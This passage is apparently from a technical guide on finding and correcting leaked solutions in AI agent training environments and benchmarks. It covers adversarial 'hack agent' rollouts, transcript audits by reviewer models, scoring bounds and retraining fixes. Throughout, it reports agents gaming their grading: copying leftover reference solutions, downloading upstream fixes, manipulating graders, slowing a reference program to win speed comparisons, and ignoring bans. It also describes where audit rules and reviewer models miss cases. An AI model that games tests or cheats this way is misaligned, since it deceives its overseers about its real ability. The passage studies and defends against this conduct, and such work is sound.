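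Builders can catch leaked solutions before training by running adversarial rollouts, in which they tell an agent to look for a leak so that they can fix it. Once training or evaluation has begun, they can catch leaks by reading transcripts, the records of what agents did in their rollouts.

### Adversarial rollouts in CodeMidas

Ye and colleagues filter their CodeMidas tasks with adversarial rollouts before training. They first run the clean-up described earlier, which deletes compiled outputs, cached copies and files left by the agents that built the task, as well as the project's own tests of the removed feature. It keeps the packages, test data and build scripts that a finished solution needs.

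Next, the team runs the hidden tests in six fresh containers, with the same settings as in training. The tests must fail in the two containers that hold the starting state and pass in the four that hold the reference solution. Repeating the runs exposes tests with inconsistent results, but it does not expose leaks.

The adversarial agent searches everything an ordinary agent could see, including compiled files, caches, the construction agents' files and installed copies of the project. It tries to recover a solution without doing the development work, and logs the commands and outputs that support each suspected leak. A separate review compares this evidence with the reference solution and the hidden tests. If the review confirms that the leaked material can replace the intended work, the team rejects the task.

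The review is necessary because an adversarial agent can also solve the task honestly. Most current models could write `merge_spans` without help, so a passing answer alone isn't evidence of a leak. The builder needs a file path and the text the agent found there.

After all the filters, 5,545 tasks remained. Ye and colleagues don't report separately how many tasks they rejected for leaks, or how many adversarial rollouts each task received. The stage that checks for leaks also filters out tasks with faulty tests and tasks that a strong model always or never solves.

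The team also trained the same model on about 8,000 tasks from before the clean-up, the six test runs and the three filters. The model trained on the 5,545 filtered tasks scored 4.59 percentage points higher on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and 0.59 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison tests all of these steps together, so it doesn't show how much the leak check contributed.

### What a clean result proves

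Let p be the chance that one adversarial rollout finds a leak in a particular image. The chance that n independent rollouts all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Rollouts that found nothing | Upper bound on the chance that one finds a leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One clean rollout therefore proves almost nothing. Thirty are more useful, but 30 for each of 5,545 tasks would be 166,350 rollouts.

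If the same recipe produced all the tasks, the builder can instead run one rollout on each of 300 randomly chosen tasks. If none finds a leak, the average chance that a rollout finds one is at most 1.0% across the collection. This is a good test of the recipe but a weak test of any single task, since about 55 of the 5,545 tasks could still contain a leak that the agent would find every time.

The bound applies only to the same model, prompt, tools and time limit. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) have one agent attack a task's grader and another repair it. They call a task "robust against the current hacker" after three failed attacks. The later attacks build on the earlier failures, so the formula for independent rollouts doesn't apply.

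Their results also show that what an agent can see affects whether it finds an exploit. In one task, agents had to write fast code for a graphics processor, and the grader compared its speed with that of a reference program. In 49 attempts, agents that couldn't see the grader's code never thought of slowing down the reference program. By the formula, their chance of finding this trick was at most 5.9%. Agents that could read the grader's code used the trick twice.

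A builder looking for leftovers should tell the adversarial agent more than an ordinary agent would know. For example, an agent shown the faulty `intervals` Dockerfile would see the line `pip install .` and know to look in `site-packages`. The agent shouldn't receive the reference solution, because a reviewer would then struggle to tell whether it had recovered the answer or already had it.

The prompt should also not forbid the use of existing solutions. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, several models never opened the visible `admin/` folder once the prompt prohibited it. An adversarial agent under the same ban could report no solutions even if the image contained many.

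### Searching again after each repair

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes repeated adversarial searches. After cleaning its coding environments, the team runs a "hack agent" on them. The agent is given examples of routes from earlier experiments, such as cached files and preinstalled copies of the project, and also looks for new ones.

The agent found many routes that the team had not seen in training and that its clean-up did not cover. The team extended the clean-up and ran the agent again, which exposed further weaknesses. The team repeated this until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. The report doesn't include the number of rollouts for the last round, so a reader can't calculate a bound.

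The search is worth repeating because one task can have several faults. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models tried to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks and succeeded on 409 (22%). They found different exploits within the same tasks, so blocking one could leave others open. The count includes every kind of exploit, not just leaked solutions. But a task can also have several leftovers, as happened with the faulty `intervals` Dockerfile.

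### Auditing transcripts throughout a training run

The *Avalon-M1* team audited its 147 training environments every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. For each session, the team extracted every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended, and then ran four kinds of checks.

| Check | What the team looked for |
|---|---|
| Run-wide rules | Events that should never happen, such as two final results in one session or an infinite reward |
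| Health rates | Sessions lost to faults in the environment or the infrastructure |
| Signatures | Commands that read the grader's files, fetch code from the internet or go beyond the starting commit in Git, and feedback that resembles the answer |
| Scores | Many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment |

Checking scores can reveal a fault even if nobody knows what to search for. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly 28.74 points, the score earned by a program that printed "error" for every input. This was 75% of the best honest result.

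For the three best sessions, the team rebuilt the submitted program from the agent's edits and checked what it did. Rebuilding a program this way could also expose a copied solution, for example if a long, finished file appears in a single step without drafts.

The team confirmed every finding against the raw logs before acting on it. During the run, it merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. These fixes also dealt with crashes, grading errors and badly designed rewards, so 305 isn't the number of leaked solutions.

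One of the team's lessons is that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", where the policy is the model in training. The team first found many of the problems in rollouts rather than in code review. The lesson is plausible because a reviewer might inspect an environment once, while the model attempts its tasks many times and receives a reward whenever a shortcut works.

Closing one route to a reference solution can also lead agents to use another. The team removed later commits from the history of OpenSWE, a set of repair tasks. In an audit after this change, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, while the others scored 0.05, a difference that would give agents a reason to switch. *Avalon-M1* gives no download rate from before the change, so it is unclear how many did.

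The team recommends fixing the cause of a leak rather than its symptom. If a transcript shows an agent copying a function from `build/lib`, the builder should therefore rebuild the image from the stripped source instead of deleting only that folder.

Repairs can also hinder honest agents. The team fixed 23 environments in which restrictions blocked honest work or the agent couldn't see its results. It now uses rollouts to measure how often a restriction blocks honest work, and it makes each block temporary so that the environment can check the agent again instead of shutting it out for the rest of the session.

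Transcripts can also show that a safeguard was never active. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into tasks for agents, had declared its containers isolated from the network. Later inspection found 455 commands aimed at the original projects' code in 5,314 trials. Twenty-one of the commands had succeeded, and 13 of those trials counted as solved. Nineteen set-up scripts had changed the network setting to public, so the containers that ran didn't match their task files. A builder who tries to mask an installed copy of a project could make a similar mistake, and a transcript would reveal it if an agent read a file that was meant to be masked.

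The builder should store these records where the agent can't change them. *Avalon-M1* agents can rewrite almost any file in their sandbox, so the team logs every tool call outside it.

### CAISI's transcript reviewers

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review system for evaluations. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had language models review them. Each reviewer model receives:

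- the full transcript, including tool calls and their outputs
- the original score and information about the intended solution
- a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else.

Three models review each transcript. For each suspected case of cheating, each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the scores and reports cases with an average of at least 5.

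CAISI began with "overzealous" reviewers, which flagged, for example, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the rules. Cases where the reviewers disagreed helped identify unclear rules. Telling the reviewers about the intended solution greatly reduced false alarms, especially in security tasks, where the flag to be found can be hidden in many legitimate ways.

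A builder looking for leftovers needs to add the opposite rule and have the reviewer also flag answers that match the reference solution unusually closely, like the Mako function that included a comment about issue 366. An agent that copies the reference solution produces an answer identical to the expected one.

CAISI checked by hand every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Checking flagged cases removes false alarms but can't reveal the cases the tool missed. Estimating how many it missed requires reading transcripts it didn't flag, or planting known cases among the transcripts.

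A small random sample of transcripts is likely to miss rare cheating. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 transcripts that confirmed four cases of cheating, all on the same task. A random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 9% chance of including any of the four. Choosing transcripts with suspicious features is more efficient. The *Occamy-1.0* team looks for unusually high rewards after little work, and marks a case as "unknown" for human review if the evidence is incomplete.

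### How reliable the reviewers are

A reviewer model working only from the transcript can perform worse than chance. *BenchShield* (2026) tested one on 40 transcripts. The model was given the task and the original result, but not how the grader had arrived at the reward. It missed 65% of the cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as cheating. The test was small and covered many kinds of cheating. Copying a leftover solution should be easier to recognise, because the command that reads the solution is usually in the transcript.

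Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take planted shortcuts, two reviewer models agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases chosen largely for their difficulty, each model matched the human judgement only 19 times. The two models agreed on 23 of these cases, but were both wrong on 5 of them. Averaging three reviewers, as CAISI does, therefore doesn't replace human review.

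Wang and colleagues, who built AuraForge, first used simple rules to choose which transcripts a model should read. The rules flagged any run with a command that read an installed package or an older revision, fetched code from a hosting site, or installed a fixed version of a package. About a quarter of the SusVibes runs were flagged. A model then read each flagged run and had to cite the steps in which the agent obtained the answer. It confirmed roughly two-thirds of them, which gives the 16% mentioned earlier.

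A run counted as retrieval if the agent viewed the reference implementation, or something directly derived from it, by any route. Reading the current source files or installing the declared dependencies didn't count.

This two-step method is a sensible default because the model doesn't have to read most transcripts. But the model never sees a run that the rules don't flag. The rules above could miss an agent that read the answer in a log under `/tmp`, so *Avalon-M1*'s check of the best-scoring sessions is worth adding.

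### Cost, coverage and false alarms

| | Adversarial rollouts | Transcript review |
|---|---|---|
| When a leak comes to light | Before training, so the model never learns from it | After an agent has used it, perhaps many times |
| Main cost | Extra rollouts for each task, repeated after every repair | Reading rollouts that would have taken place anyway |
| Coverage | Leaks that a determined agent can find within its time limit | Anything the agents did, over far more attempts |
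| Typical false alarm | A harmless file, or an honest solution that the agent reports as a leak | An agent that reads a library for a legitimate reason |
| Typical miss | A route that needs a stronger model or more information | An unfamiliar route, or a leak that no agent has used yet |

False alarms from adversarial rollouts are usually easier to resolve than those from transcripts, because the agent has to point to a file that a reviewer can compare with the reference solution. With a transcript, the reviewer also has to judge what the agent was doing. For example, *AppSci-Bench*'s deliberately sensitive text search flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they had invented.

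Adversarial rollouts are the better choice for a small benchmark, because auditors can run 30 attempts on each of a few hundred tasks and one leak can spoil published results. For a training collection with tens of thousands of tasks, they may only be able to run one or two attempts per task. They then have to rely more on transcripts and rerun the adversarial agent wherever those show something suspicious.

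### Agents told to look for leaks and agents in training

One objection to adversarial rollouts is that the agent has been told to cheat, whereas an agent in training is rewarded only for passing the tests. The adversarial agent might spend an hour decoding a cache that no ordinary agent would open, and the builder would then repair or reject a task that was unlikely to cause problems in training.

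The objection is right that an adversarial rollout doesn't measure how often a leak will be used. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied small models rewarded by language-model judges, which accepted some meaningless answers, such as a single bracket. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each kind of answer and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two. In the main experiment, models came to exploit a flaw in 12 runs, and the first flaw exploited was always the one with the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

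A complete leaked solution nearly always passes the tests, so the product depends mainly on how often the model opens the file. The adversarial prompt changes that rate, so the builder has to estimate it by running agents with the ordinary training prompt and counting how many open the file.

A low count is still a poor reason to leave the leak in place. If 1% of ordinary rollouts open the file and the model makes 32 attempts at the task, as in CodeMidas training, the chance that at least one finds the answer is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. Training can then make the behaviour more common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. Some models that rarely cheated at first reached a 50% cheating rate sooner than models that had started with a higher rate. These experiments also used small models, so cheating may spread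 at a different speed in larger ones.

It therefore makes sense to fix every confirmed leak, and to use ordinary rollouts only to decide which to fix first. A model in training may also learn to find leaks that the adversarial agent missed, which is more worrying. For this reason, the *MiMo-V2.6* team kept auditing transcripts even after its hack agent had stopped finding exploits. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training, but with about 25,000 rollouts in each training step, that could still mean up to 500 cases per step.

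## Measuring the effect of a leak and correcting for it

A leaked solution inflates a score only if an agent looks for it, finds it, and then passes a task it would otherwise have failed. Many studies measure just one of these steps, so they can report a high percentage even when the leak has very little effect on the score.

In the faulty `intervals` image, an agent that lists `site-packages` in the hope of finding `merge_spans` has attempted to find the leaked solution. The attempt succeeds if the agent opens the installed copy. If the agent then passes the hidden tests with the copied code, it has used the leak but may not have needed it, because most models can write this function themselves.

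Suppose agents search for leftover reference solutions in 40% of rollouts, 5% of the images contain one, and half of the searches in those images find it. Agents then obtain a solution in 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1% of rollouts, so the leak can raise the score by at most one percentage point.

### Searches in containers without an answer

Gui ran eight models and a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, three times on each of his 20 tasks. The agents used an unprivileged account and could only read files and propose a plan. The hardened container held no answer, so his results show attempts and nothing else. Outside the repository, he counts searches of these places:

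| Where agents looked | Example |
|---|---|
| Temporary folders | `find /tmp -name *.patch` |
| Installed source code, libraries and headers | `ls /usr/src` |
| Kernel build folders and firmware | `ls /lib/modules` |
| Installed packages, their caches and indexes | `ls /var/cache/apt/archives` |
| The whole file system, by name or content | `find /` or `grep /` |
| The sandbox's mounted folders and network settings | `ls /run/secrets` |

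Not all of these searches are suspicious. In one task, FFmpeg's configure script failed to link a library, and every model queried the installed packages. Gui regards this as ordinary engineering, since anyone fixing a build needs to know what is installed.

In the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, 37 of the 80 model-task combinations included at least one search outside the repository. Without the configure task, the count is 29 of 72, or 40%. Each combination covers three runs, so the share of individual runs with such a search may be much lower. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched outside the repository on nine of the ten tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so only on the configure task. Opus 4.8 also did so only on the configure task, out of all 20 tasks.

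In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual and the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, with three runs per task. They removed future commits and other solution material from the containers. Three language models judged each transcript by majority vote, deciding whether the agent had tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut had helped.

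With an ordinary prompt and the network off, they report these shares of SWE-bench Multilingual runs:

| Model | Tried any shortcut | Tried one in the "Other" category | Succeeded in that category | Passed with help from any shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.7% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.3% | 37.2% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.0% | 54.8% | 0.1% | 26.3% |

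The first column includes blocked downloads, searches of the Git history, and code that the model recalled from training. The "Other" category is the closest to leftovers and covers searches of local files and package caches for newer code, attempts to read the reference patch or hidden tests, and anything that fits nowhere else. Agents often looked in such places but almost never found anything useful. Nearly all the successful shortcuts used code recalled from training, and cleaning the container cannot prevent that.

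DeepSWE gave a similar result. With the network off, agents tried something in the "Other" category in 23.9% to 59.5% of runs and never succeeded.

### How far to trust the judges

Ludwig and Ahmad checked the judges against their own reading of 400 Qwen transcripts. They agreed with the panel on 87.8% of decisions about attempts and 82.3% of decisions about successes. The sample favoured tasks whose results differed between settings, so it was probably harder than average.

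Agreement was lowest, at 70%, for successes with the ordinary prompt and the network off. The judges found 30 successes in those 100 runs and the people found 24, but only 12 were found by both. The totals are close enough for a rough estimate of the rate, but the judgments are a poor basis for deciding which individual passes to cancel.

Ludwig and colleagues also tested an instruction to work independently. In it, they prohibited searching installed packages and caches, reading hidden information on the disk and recalling upstream code, and warned that any solution obtained with outside help would be discarded. With the network off, attempts in the "Other" category fell to between 0.2% and 0.9% of SWE-bench Multilingual runs. Pass rates changed by no more than about two percentage points, which makes sense because those searches had found almost nothing.

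The real drop may be smaller. In the sample with the instruction included and network access enabled, people found shortcut attempts in 33% of runs, while the judges found them in only 21%. The Mako agent also ignored a similar ban when it could access a complete copy.

### Planted solutions

An experimenter who puts a solution in the environment can record every access to it without a judge. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text games such as Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word. They hid the answer in a file and gave the agent tools for browsing a simulated file system.

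The study tested 12 models on 11 games, with five sequences of three games each. On average, models opened the hidden solution in 12.7% of sequences. The rate was zero for three models, including GPT-5.4, and 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Opening the file reliably raised the share of games won, so in this case successful access usually affected the score.

Fewer agents read the Wordle answer as the team moved it into deeper folders, added decoys and finally encrypted it. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to find it themselves. A leftover solution in an obscure folder may therefore affect some models and not others, which distorts a comparison between them.

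Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace the agent if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less when threatened.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth and colleagues also tried instructions that described the problem without naming the visible `admin/` folder that held the solution and tests. With a warning of a possible information leak, four of the five models opened the files in 2.3% to 5.7% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 52.3%. With an instruction not to access files containing solutions or tests, the rates were 0% to 3.4% for the four models and 7.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

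The second instruction is useful because the builder doesn't need to know where a leftover is. But an agent can follow it only if it recognises the file as a solution. The README in `admin/` made that obvious, whereas an old `spans.py` in `build/lib` isn't labelled as the answer.

### Passes that used a leak in an ordinary benchmark

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, includes an audit of the largest model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model attempted each of the 89 tasks eight times and passed 500 of 712 rollouts. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every pass, using the transcript, the task description, the reference solution and the grader's output. It flagged 24 passes (4.8%) across ten tasks.

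| What the agent did | Flagged passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in a setup or generator script | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the original project's public repository | 5 |
| Used correct results visible in supplied files, such as the Git history or a reference program | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution and tests | 4 |
| Manipulated the grader | 2 |

The eight answers in scripts are leftovers in the container, and some of the five cases with supplied files may be too. Leftovers therefore account for 8 to 13 of the flagged passes, or 1.6% to 2.6% of all passes. This is the most direct of these measurements for a benchmark in normal use, although it comes from one model and one judge. The audit covered only passes, so it does not measure how often searches were unsuccessful.

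Audits rarely count how often a leftover solution is read, because many have no category for it. *LEGO-RL*, for example, reports rates for reading the Git history (4.6% to 20.5%), downloading the fix (1.9%) and editing test files (2.4% to 19.4%), but not for reading a leftover copy of the solution.

### Is searching a habit learned in training?

Gui believes that models learned to search because their training environments leaked the answer. Ordinary debugging explains some of the searches, such as those in the configure task, but not all. In a task about a race condition in Linux, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked for a second copy of the affected source file, then checked the package archive in case "Debian has kernel source packages cached". A newer copy of the source could supply the fix for the bug but would be little help in diagnosing it.

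Difficulty clearly affects how much models cheat. When Roth and colleagues made the same games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models cheated more. Gui saw the same tendency but measured difficulty less directly, using the variation in reward between runs, which is also low for a task that every run fails. The two tasks that prompted no searches were at least small: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list.

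But models behaved very differently on the same tasks, which difficulty can't explain. Their training or the test conditions may be responsible. Gui concludes from his baseline that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Yet Cursor found that Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes in most of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs, and the Mako agent also used Opus 4.8. Gui's agents could only read and plan, while Jain notes that attempts increased when Cursor told a model to keep working without stopping. A model that doesn't search in one test may therefore do so under other instructions.

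There is good evidence that training can produce this kind of behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit flaws in a task. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 types that were not in the training data. Without being asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

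So Gui's explanation is plausible, with difficulty as the trigger, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with leaky images and one with clean ones, and compare how often each copy searches a clean container.

### Rescoring and its limits

The quickest correction is to count every flagged pass as a failure. For K2-Horizon, this leaves 476 passes out of 712 and lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

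That figure is a lower estimate, provided the judge found every case, because the model might have solved some of the flagged tasks honestly. Let H be the number of unflagged passes, F the number of flagged ones, N the number of rollouts, and q the share of flagged passes that would have succeeded without the leak:

corrected score = (H + qF) / N

| Assumed q | Corrected K2-Horizon score |
|---|---|
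| 0 | 66.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% |
| 1 | 70.2% |

The transcripts can help estimate q. In one rollout, the agent had to recover data from an encrypted database log, but opening the database deleted the log. The agent found an access token in the container, located the benchmark's public repository and downloaded another copy of the log. It then recovered the data itself. Without the download it would have failed, so this pass should count as a failure even though the agent did much of the work.

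The choice of q hardly matters with only 24 flagged passes, but it matters a great deal when cheating is common. Jain reports that an auditing agent found retrieved fixes in 63% of Opus 4.8's successful SWE-bench Pro runs. Counting these runs as failures would have lowered the score from 87.1% to about 32%. Cursor instead reran the benchmark with the routes to the fixes closed, and the model scored 73.0%.

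The table compares both methods, with the runs of Ludwig and colleagues as further examples. Their original runs had network access, but their reruns did not.

| Model and benchmark | Original score | Flagged passes counted as failures | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 32.2% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Multilingual | 80.6% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.7% | 23.8% | 75.1% |
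| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, SWE-bench Multilingual | 89.6% | 17.5% | 76.9% |

If the rerun reflects Opus's real ability, q was about 0.74, so Opus could have passed roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it retrieved the fix without it. That value doesn't apply to K2-Horizon, whose flagged passes came from a few unusual tasks.

### Rerunning in a repaired image

A rerun gives the better estimate because it measures what the agent does when the answer is missing. It can also change how models compare. In Cursor's reruns on SWE-bench Multilingual, its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 79.2% to 71.6%, and from ninth to last among 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

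Cursor replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked the network except for package downloads. It made both changes at once, so the drop in scores doesn't show how much each route contributed. The drop also doesn't measure the effect of leftover files. A builder can measure the effect of an installed copy by removing only that copy and keeping the model version, prompt, time limit and network settings the same.

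The builder should repeat every rollout of an affected task, including the failures. Agents tend to search when they are stuck, so the flagged passes tend to come from the least promising attempts. Replacing only those with fresh attempts can make the new score too high. For K2-Horizon, repeating all eight attempts on the ten affected tasks would take 80 rollouts, compared with 712 for the full set of tasks. But if the other images were built with the same recipe, they may contain leaks that no agent has used yet, so it is safer to rebuild every image and rerun every task.

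The agents may also switch to another route in the repaired image, as they did in *Avalon-M1*, so the new transcripts need an audit too.

A clean rerun can still overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass, partly because they knew details the task descriptions left out. Weak tests also inflate scores. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) examined 17,861 repair tasks that had passed the standard checks and judged the tests too loose in 30%. In one task, which asked for a class to be renamed, a single line that gave the old class a second name passed all 20 tests.

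### Publishing the repaired benchmark

A repaired benchmark needs a new version number, because its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The release notice should list the affected tasks, the kind of leak, the new image digests, and the old and new scores for each model that the builder has rerun. Old results can stay public if they are clearly labeled with the old version number.

The version has to cover everything that shapes the agent's environment. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes repairs in the adapter, the code that connects the benchmark to the agent framework, and warns that the official images may remain unpatched. Two teams can therefore report results on the same benchmark even though their environments contain different leaks. SWE-bench had already removed later commits from its images, but Cursor was still using older copies.

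The adapter repair moves the original Git folder to a hidden path under `/var/lib/apt` and restores it for grading. The agent sees a clean repository, but it could find the original folder by searching the whole disk unless file permissions block access. Keeping the history outside the container until the agent has finished would be safer.

A correction should include costs as well as scores. An agent that copies a patch uses far fewer tokens than one that explores the code and tests its changes, according to an account of *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026). In that repaired benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 percentage points lower with the anti-hacking controls than without them. Its cost per task before the repair would also have been misleading.

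If the reference solutions have been public for a long time, a new image may not be enough. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

### Repairing a training run

When a leak turns up during training, the team should stop using the affected image, repair it, and deal with the rollouts already collected. In one method, which *MiMo-V2.6* describes, the team sets a rollout's reward to zero before calculating the group's average if a grader confirms that the agent relied on a leaked or external answer.

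Suppose 16 agents attempt `merge_spans` and four pass, one of them by copying the installed file. If each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group average, the possible treatments give these values:

| Treatment of the copied pass | Copied pass | Each honest pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward of 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Drop the rollout | No effect | +0.80 | −0.20 |
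| Set the reward to 0 | −0.19 | +0.81 | −0.19 |

Setting the reward to zero discourages copying, while dropping the rollout only avoids rewarding it. But if the model didn't copy, a zero teaches it to avoid an honest solution. Because judges and people disagree on some cases, it makes sense to give zeros only to confirmed cases and drop uncertain ones.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on models for command-line work, describes excluding confirmed cases from training and marking suspicious ones for review. The same filter should apply to transcripts that a team saves for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.

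Neither treatment reverses past training. If agents copied the answer for many training steps, the team can go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in the run. The logs show when agents first opened the leftover file and when this became common. The last checkpoint before it became common is a reasonable place to resume, using the repaired images. Going back discards the later training, so it is hard to justify for a handful of copied passes.

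There is little evidence that any of these repairs removes the habit of searching. MiMo-V2.6's comparison of training with and without its online grader tracks pass rates and rollout length, but doesn't isolate the effect of cancelling leaked rewards. Gui's results suggest that models keep searching containers that have nothing to find, so repairing the images is unlikely to be enough once a model has learned to search.

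A team can test its own repair by planting a solution, as in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, and comparing how often the repaired and old models access it under the normal training prompt. One run on each of the 89 tasks would barely distinguish an access rate of 20% from one of 10%, so the team needs several runs per task.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a different approach, inoculation prompting. The training prompt described a loophole in the test program to two small models, and they exploited it almost every time during training. When the researchers removed that instruction for testing, the cheating nearly disappeared. The team has to know about the loophole to use this method, and a team that knows where a leftover solution is can usually delete it. The method may be worth trying when deletion isn't possible, for example when the solution is in a second copy of the project that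 the test tools need.
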